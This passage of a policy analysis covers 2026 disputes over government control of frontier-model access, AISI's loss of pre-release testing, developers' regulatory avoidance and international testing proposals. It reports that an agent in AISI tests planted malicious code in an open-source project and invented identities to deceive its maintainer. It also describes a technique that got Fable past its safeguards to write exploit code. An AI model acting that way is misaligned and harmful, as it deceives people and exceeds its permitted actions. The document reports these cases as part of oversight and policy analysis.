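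As written, the ban also covered AISI's British staff, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that AISI, the US government, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total on those tests. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026).

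The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the ban kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government's letter contained no specific reasons to weigh against it.

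Access to Anthropic's models was restored in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

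The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised American testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, with its engineers working alongside them. It also agreed to tell the government about serious jailbreaks, supply computing power for government research and help develop a voluntary industry standard. None of these commitments provided anything to foreign institutes. Anthropic's international partners also had to wait for Mythos 5 while the company discussed their access with the US government.

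### Who decides which customers get a new model

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners that the government had approved. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

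Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both companies wanted the government to write down a procedure. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for vetting the most powerful models, but officials were still deciding case by case.

In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration now decided which organisations got early access to new models. Until then, the companies had chosen these partners themselves, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called the new arrangement voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes a US official as saying that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

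The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic had just lost its best products for almost three weeks because of a letter that arrived on a Friday afternoon. A company in that position may well do what officials ask, even when it has a legal right to refuse.

### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist.

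The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Anthropic wrote that only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access. That restriction doesn't explain why AISI didn't get to test the model, because AISI was able to test Mythos 5, which had also been restricted to American organisations.

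The US government may have objected this time, or AISI's own tests may have made Anthropic more cautious. In August the institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of its 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests, Ticong reports. There is no public evidence that the pause affected Mythos 5.1, but the pause is at least as good an explanation as protectionism.

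In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company warned that these figures don't predict behaviour in the real world. AISI would have been well placed to check whether the new model was really better, because it had seen Mythos 5 misbehave in a quite different set of tests.

### The September request

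On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to those releases.

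The White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a reasonable concern for a model that is very good at finding software flaws. If American agencies use the model first, they can fix their own systems before anyone else learns their weaknesses. Each extra tester also adds some risk of a leak.

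The case for keeping a model from AISI is much weaker when the public is about to get it. Anyone, including British criminals, could use Opus 5.5 from 22 September. Because the model was withheld from AISI until then, British testers could not start work before criminals had access. Britain also runs much of the same software as the United States, so it too needs time to fix flaws in it.

A senior American official gave Politico a second reason, which was that the developers were American companies, and said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But only a few weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The official's claim can be true only if American testers had finished with Astra first and left AISI enough time to test it before release.

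A rule that the United States must test first can have much the same effect as a ban on British testing. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before launch. If both institutes test it at the same time, each gets six weeks. If the American review comes first and takes four weeks, AISI has two weeks to set up its tests, find problems and get them fixed. If the review takes all six weeks, AISI has no time to test before launch, even though no one has formally refused it access.

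### The October reversal and what remains unconfirmed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, whose report appeared in The Straits Times.

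The evidence for the year's main events is uneven.

| Event in 2026 | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| The June directive, and its withdrawal | Anthropic's public statements |
| Government control over early access, July | Two unnamed sources, contradicted by a US official |
| AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it |
| The September request | Unnamed US official, and a British official who confirmed Politico's report |
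| The October reversal | The Telegraph's report |

Butcher also writes that the White House request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before the request became public, and nobody has published the date officials first made the request.

This also makes it hard to say how long Britain went without access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives a figure of 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by the first report, so the real gap was probably longer.

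The reversal lets developers share models with AISI but doesn't oblige them to. The first major chance to see whether they would came in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. There appears to be no public record of whether AISI tested either model before release. It may have done so without announcing it, since institutes don't announce every test, but the October reports alone are not evidence that normal testing has resumed.

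Even less is known about access elsewhere. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. It got Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's first partners did. Since August, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand access to frontier models, but there is no public sign that it has tested an American one before release.

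The AI Office's legal power might not help much in a dispute like the one in June. If the Commission demanded access to a model that the United States had barred foreigners from using, the developer could not obey both. It would probably keep the model out of Europe, which would protect Europeans from that product but leave the AI Office with no information about it.

### Two permissions

A foreign institute can do voluntary testing only if the developer agrees and the developer's government tolerates it. Developers agreed to AISI's testing for most of the period from 2024 to 2026, and few people seem to have worried that their government might object. Narayan told Reuters that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model, and that Britain would consider regulation if circumstances changed.

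It can be hard to tell whether a company or its government stopped access to a model. American officials said in July that release decisions belonged to the companies, but in September Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating wider access with the government. A developer that wanted to avoid a critical tester could therefore blame its government, and a government that wanted to keep a model in the country could say the company had decided. AISI had recently embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic by reporting what their agents did in its laboratory, so it is plausible that a developer would want to avoid its tests, but nothing public shows that either company used the request in this way.

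The disagreement was over who could see the models and how soon, so shared standards or a common pass mark would not have changed either decision. This is a different problem from forum shopping, because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't look for a lenient regulator abroad, and AISI couldn't have approved or refused their models anyway. The US government wasn't simply being lenient either, since in June it took a product away from its own citizens on evidence that the developer considered trivial.

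The 2024 memorandum didn't prevent it either. The institutes had agreed to share access to models, but the models belonged to companies, and a memorandum between two institutes does not bind the White House. Agreements between testers help them decide who tests what and how to compare the results, but can't guarantee that they will have access to any models.

Some observers think Britain should plan for less access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He considered any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal suggests he was too pessimistic about the short run, but his reasoning still holds. The more valuable the United States considers its lead in AI, the more it will see early access as a favour to grant or refuse.

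Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it research neglected problems, such as how to trace the actions of AI agents, and help build a British industry of private testers. They also point out that other national institutes and some American evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. These are good uses of a skilled staff, and they might give the United States more reason to keep Britain involved. But British ministers would not learn from any of them what an unreleased model can do.

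### Could one strong home tester protect everyone?

Britain may not need its own tests if the American ones are good enough. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It is close to the developers, and the US government has shown it can take a model off the market within hours. Americans would suffer from a dangerous model too, so CAISI has good reason to test carefully. If it gets Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable, British users get the same fix. A single tester also saves money and means fewer people could leak an unreleased model.

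This argument is strongest for flaws that are equally dangerous everywhere, such as a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon. It is weaker where countries' interests differ, because CAISI has less reason to test whether a model gives safe answers in Welsh or can break into a British hospital's computers. A policy of securing American systems first also means securing other countries' systems later.

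CAISI may also lack the capacity to handle all the testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, sending everything through CAISI would leave the larger team waiting for the smaller one's results. Foreign governments that relied on an understaffed US regulator would miss whatever it missed, as with the 737 MAX.

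American testing is also voluntary. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil report in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that the Commerce Department announced its agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft in May, and that the details later disappeared from its website. In August officials met technology companies to finalise a review process, but it was unclear whether they would ever publish it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The process would cover only "closed" models, which their developers keep under tight control. A foreign government that relied on it would need another tester for models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones.

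Foreign governments currently learn very little from an American review. After the June ban, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This was a developer's summary of a conclusion about its own product. To rely on the result, British ministers would need CAISI's own report, stating the exact version the researchers tested, the methods and settings they used, how long they spent, which attacks succeeded and what they didn't test.

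Foreign governments would want warnings as well as reports. If CAISI found a serious flaw two days before a worldwide launch, a foreign government would need to hear about it in time to protect its hospitals and banks. The United States would have to promise this in advance, because during an emergency its officials would be busy securing their own systems.

Finally, foreign governments would need some way to check that the reports were accurate, but they wouldn't have to repeat every test. Suppose CAISI reported 200 test results and 20 of them were wrong. A foreign institute that repeated 20 tests chosen at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one error. Spot checks would take a tenth of the work of a full set of tests and would give CAISI a strong reason to be careful. They wouldn't reveal dangers that CAISI hadn't thought to test for, so foreign institutes would still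 need time for some tests of their own. Both kinds of check require access to the model before release, which the White House asked developers in September to withhold from AISI.

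## How frontier developers respond to different national rules

Developers as well as governments keep models out of particular countries. Developers choose where, when, and in what form to release a model, and they often blame local rules when they release it later in some countries.

In most countries an AI developer needs no licence to put a chatbot online, so to avoid a rule it mostly has to change the product or the release, whereas a crypto exchange, which does need a licence, can look for the country that grants one most easily. Such a change is regulatory arbitrage if the developer still sells essentially the same thing to the same people under lighter rules. A developer that stays out of a strict country gives up its customers there, and one that alters its product to satisfy the rule is complying, so neither is engaged in arbitrage. The boundaries are blurred, and *Red Teaming AI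 Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance of the EU AI Act and illegal evasion.

### Moving the company or its paperwork

Marwala warned in his UNU article that developers might move their work to countries with lighter rules, but he named no developer that had done so. Moving would do little to avoid the AI Act, which covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Lancieri and colleagues thought President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety measures, might draw companies to the United States, but most leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were already there.

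Changing which subsidiary deals with customers is much cheaper. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users' personal data, which made Ireland's regulator its lead supervisor under EU privacy law. Italy's regulator, which had forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in 2023, would now normally have to go through the Irish regulator. OpenAI said it had chosen Dublin for its skilled workforce and support for innovation.

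OpenAI's switch to Irish privacy supervision resembles forum shopping, because its product and customers stayed the same while its supervisor changed. Lancieri and colleagues even say that tech companies captured the Irish privacy regulator. Ireland did fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, though other European regulators had to push it to do so. But many American companies have their European headquarters in Ireland for tax and staffing reasons, so OpenAI might have chosen it anyway. The switch also did not let OpenAI choose who supervises its models under the AI Act, because the Commission does that itself.

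### Releasing late or with features missing

In June 2024 Apple said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to European iPhones that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and argued that having to open its systems to rivals could endanger users' privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025.

The DMA seems to have contributed to the delay, because Europeans could use the same features months earlier on Macs, which the DMA's rules for iPhones did not cover. But part of the delay was ordinary commercial timing. The March update also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have had to wait for their own language even without the DMA.

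In June 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta responded that without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience", and held back its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe. The assistant launched in the EU in March 2025 with text chat only, although users elsewhere could already generate images. Meta blamed Europe's complex regulatory system for the delay.

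Microsoft also delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure how to comply with the DMA, according to ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026). This explanation comes from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes many of these rules, not from Microsoft.

These delays concerned competition and privacy law, not tests for dangerous abilities, so they are weak evidence that mandatory safety testing would drive developers away. They do show that a large company will delay a release in a rich market by nine months.

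A company can also delay a release to bargain with regulators. When European customers can't use a product that Americans have, they may blame the regulator, and the company can offer to release it if the rules change. We can't tell from a company's announcement whether it needed the time to comply, wanted to put pressure on EU regulators, or both.

### Excluding a region by licence

Meta has restricted the use of some of its downloadable models in the EU. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, did not allow individuals living in the EU or companies based there to use its multimodal models. Llama 4 had a similar exclusion when it was released in April 2025.

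The exclusion did not apply to people who only used a product built on the models. A French start-up could not legally build an app on Llama 4, but an American company could build the same app and sell it in France. French customers could therefore still get the technology, while French developers lost the business.

Meta's approach is closer to arbitrage than Apple's delay is, because the technology can still reach European customers. It could also shift legal duties to another company. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company may count as the model's provider. It would then be responsible for a model that it did not train and probably knows much less about than Meta does.

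Regional exclusions can have different motives. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they operated. It cited security risks and gave up customers to keep its models from a rival country.

### Declining a voluntary code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

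Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as having signed the whole code and xAI as having signed one chapter.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
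| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba |

In July 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the EU's code of practice, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the code's safety chapter two weeks later, but called the copyright rules an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation.

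Refusing to sign the EU code of practice doesn't exempt a developer from the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must show compliance by other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta gave up the prospect of both to avoid commitments it disliked, which looks more like bargaining than arbitrage. xAI accepted the chapter most relevant to dangerous abilities, so its partial signature is poor evidence that developers are avoiding safety rules.

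### Using a model before releasing it

A developer can also get a lot of value from a model without selling it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. It described the model as research and did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical skill for several months.

Internal use has since become more important. Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs part of a letter dated 29 November 2026, in which AISI wrote that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

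Rules that begin at release don't cover a model while its developer uses it only internally. A recital of the AI Act also excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided this use isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer can therefore stay outside these rules by delaying release in every country, without having to choose a lenient one. Developers have good reasons to try a model internally first, including finding its faults, but a test scheduled for the week before release would come too late if an agent had already broken out of the company's systems.

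### A game between governments and companies

Lancieri and colleagues describe what happens within one country as a sequence of decisions.

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, the company decides whether to comply or evade.
3. If the company evades, the government decides whether to enforce the rules harder, for instance against conduct abroad, or to tolerate the evasion.
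4. The company can leave the market if staying costs too much.

A country ends up with no regulation, or developers comply with its rules, partly evade them or withdraw. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an example of evasion. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned it in January 2025, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In response, the regulator ordered its chatbot blocked.

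Whether a developer complies with a market's rules can depend on how likely it is to be fined. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $20 billion and earns $300 million a year in profit from one market, where compliance would cost $50 million. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million, which is the rate the Commission has been able to impose on model developers since August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If evasion carries a 10% chance of the full fine, its expected cost is $60 million, so the developer complies. At a 5% chance, the expected cost falls to $30 million, and evasion is cheaper than compliance.

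In a smaller market that brings in only $40 million, the same rules and a 10% chance of being caught would make the developer leave, because complying with the rules and breaking them would each cost more than the market is worth. A small country therefore has to keep compliance cheap or regulate together with others.

Lancieri and colleagues then consider many countries acting at once and describe four possible results. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage. They may harmonise their rules or recognise one another's. One powerful market may set the standard for everyone. Finally, each country may insist on its own regime until companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

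*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation that may push countries with similar interests to form clubs. The researchers expected governments to set their own policies on matters such as data and computing power, and to cooperate only where the benefits were clear. They also worried that if rules converged, the result might be what companies wanted.

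### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe companies applying the EU's rules to their products worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched iPhones to USB-C chargers everywhere after the EU required them.

According to Bradford, companies tend to follow one market's rules everywhere when that market is large, its regulators are capable and strict, its consumers can't move elsewhere, and separate versions of the product aren't worth making. For example, if a separate European version of an AI model costs $80 million a year and following European rules everywhere costs $30 million, the developer will make one version. But if following those rules everywhere would also reduce sales outside Europe by $200 million, it will make two.

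The game and the Brussels effect fit different examples.

| Example | In the game | Brussels effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's and Meta's late EU launches | Temporary withdrawal | No, because other markets got the products first |
| Meta's text-only assistant | Compliance with a local version | No |
| Meta's licence exclusion | Partial withdrawal | No |
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sign the code | Compliance | Possibly |
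| DeepSeek's answer to Italy | Evasion, then tougher enforcement | No |

Companies split products by region when they can do so cheaply. A developer can easily switch off image generation for European accounts, but training a second frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive. A developer that has tested a model for hacking skills also has no reason to ignore the results when making decisions elsewhere. The Brussels effect, in which EU rules change what companies do worldwide, will therefore probably appear mainly in rules about how developers build and test models.

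*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the EU code. This fits the Brussels effect, but OpenAI had published its own framework for testing dangerous abilities in 2023, before the code existed, so the code's drafters could borrow from developers' existing practices. To show that the EU changed OpenAI's behaviour, we would need to find a test or safeguard that OpenAI added because of the code and then applied worldwide.

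Compliance is also hard to verify. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cybersecurity and loss of human control. An open letter described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) objects that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. A developer could sign the code and stay in Europe but do less than it promised, and outsiders would count this as a success for the Brussels effect.

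### Would a British testing law cost Britain its access?

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, also reports his view that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that he thought it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

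Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer loses less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. According to Business Quarter, Reynolds argues that Britain also needs advanced models to defend itself against attackers who use them. Officials fear that if Britain creates a new regulator, AISI could lose the early access that American developers now give it voluntarily.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), probably gives the best reply. It points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, and lists the lack of legal powers to demand that access among ten gaps in British policy.

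By September, as Kelly reported, Britain had already lost early access to some American models, even though it had not passed any law. In July another Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for this technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Avoiding legislation has not made Britain's access secure, though it may keep American companies friendlier.

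Developers might also find a testing law easy to obey. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI access to their models for years, so a legal duty to continue would add little work. They would be more likely to leave if the law let Britain delay a worldwide launch, or if they feared that thirty other countries would pass similar laws with different tests. A law could reduce both risks by requiring access for a fixed period, say four weeks, without giving AISI a veto. Many supporters of regulation want more than this, but it would still be stronger than the present arrangement.

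The EU's experience gives Reynolds's critics some support. Its rules are broader than a testing duty and it can restrict access to a model, yet the largest American developers except Meta signed its code. But the EU has a bigger market, and its power to demand models is only a few months old. Developers might react differently if the Commission insisted on testing an American model before release.

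A British law couldn't override an American ban on sharing a model, and neither could the AI Office's powers. If the British law and the American ban conflicted, Britain would probably lose the model and Reynolds would be right. His argument depends more on how likely such a conflict is than on the cost of the tests, and that likelihood is very hard to estimate after a year in which American policy changed several times.

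The government has not rejected all new powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers could choose whether to use this power, unlike a duty to test every model, but it is hard to see why developers would leave over the duty and ignore the power.

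### Models that anyone can download

All these responses depend on the developer controlling who uses its model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. DeepSeek published its R1 model this way in January 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that publishing models was more about culture than business. There is little reason to think DeepSeek did it to avoid foreign regulators, but it had that effect. Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot ten days after R1's release, but Italians could still download the model.

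The most capable open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the strongest public models. Byrne's committee notes that they are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, wants independent testing before release to cover open-weight models too. But a testing arrangement among, say, Britain, the EU and the United States could not require Chinese developers to take part.

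The gap limits how long such an arrangement can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. Suppose the members find that a new American model can break into hospital computers, and its developer adds safeguards that work perfectly. If a Chinese open-weight model reaches the same level six months later, the safeguards give hospitals six months to fix their systems. This helps, particularly if the testers tell hospitals what to fix, but the benefit would almost disappear if the gap closed or if hospitals needed two years.

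Safeguards are also weaker on a downloaded model. A company that runs its own model can filter requests, ban users and quickly fix a fault for everyone. Someone with the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies. If two models have the same dangerous skill and do equally well in a safeguard test, the downloadable one may still be much more dangerous.

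Governments outside China can still act. Any institute can download an open-weight model and test it without permission, as the international network did with Llama. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through cloud companies, which governments can regulate. Neither measure stops a skilled group from running a model on its own computers.

Open-weight models can also weaken support for testing within the arrangement. If British tests delay an American model by two months, some customers may switch to an untested Chinese open-weight model, and the American developer will cite those customers when it asks for lighter rules. More customers will switch if the two models are close in quality, but most will probably wait if the tests take only a few weeks and the untested model is clearly worse.

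## Proposals for required testing that several countries would accept

A country that fears losing access to models if it alone requires tests could act jointly with others. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission took a small step in this direction by calling for mandatory tests before release. They didn't settle who would run the tests or whether other countries would have to accept the results, and a developer's chances of finding a lenient tester depend largely on both.

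### The September call and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September, the Finnish President's version of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) had signatories from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. A day later, the Dutch government's version had signatories from 21 countries.

The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

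The word "mandatory" appears in the request to companies but not in the request to governments. Taken literally, this wording would have each developer make testing compulsory in its own protocol, without requiring any government to pass a law.

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The signatories therefore did not include the two countries where most leading developers are based, or Britain, which has the most experienced foreign testers of American models.

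Nine governments and nine companies signed a follow-up, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), on 9 November. Britain, France and Japan joined this time, but the United States, China and India did not. Germany and the European Commission, which had signed in September, were not on the new list. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

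The November text no longer mentions mandatory testing before release. Developers promise to support independent evaluation where it is proportionate to the risk, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets AISI test its models could sign this without changing anything.

Other parts of the declaration go further than the September call. Developers commit to having a way to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do this, a small country could at least compare different institutes' findings.

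The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain wants a wider agreement during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposes the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but countries can agree to a principle much more easily than to required testing. AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. For now, a common test could show that a model is dangerous but not reliably show that it is safe.

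### What governments already ask for

A week after the September call, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know the standards. Since each company hires its own auditor, it can also look for a lenient one without leaving the country.

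California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a binding law passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They don't have to let an outsider test the model or wait for the state's approval. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, the law lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and it gives public bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

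Britain is working on technical practices that developers can adopt voluntarily. The AI Security Institute hopes these could later inform formal standards, and wants them to cover risks that appear while a model is still in development. In November, Britain also signed a statement with Norway on sharing good practice in testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that it creates no rights or obligations, so neither country has to accept the other's results.

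| Arrangement | Force | Who examines the model | Accepts assessments or rules from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration | Political promise | Independent evaluators, "as appropriate" | Countries may recognise others' standards |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors that the companies hire | None reported |
| SB 53 | State law | The developer | Equivalent federal rules, for incident reports only |
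| British best practice | Voluntary | AISI, by agreement | No |
| EU AI Act | EU law | The developer, with checks by the AI Office | Foreign assessment bodies, for high-risk systems only |

SB 53 lets California's emergency services office designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by following those rules. This saves paperwork, but California would be accepting only the federal government's reporting rules, not its judgement that a model is safe.

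Article 39 of the EU AI Act comes closer to mutual recognition. It lets assessment bodies in another country carry out the assessments that European ones do, if that country has an agreement with the EU. Under such an agreement, a Canadian laboratory could assess a face-recognition system for sale in France. No such agreement for AI appears to exist yet, and the article wouldn't cover a standalone frontier model.

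The Paris signatories commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Norway could therefore recognise a British standard instead of writing its own, but it would still have to decide whether to trust a British test result. No government appears to have a rule requiring it to accept another's safety assessment of a frontier model.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

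Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a much stricter system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Each government would license and supervise its own developers. States would also create an International AI Organization, which would inspect governments rather than companies and certify a jurisdiction if its rules and enforcement met an international standard.

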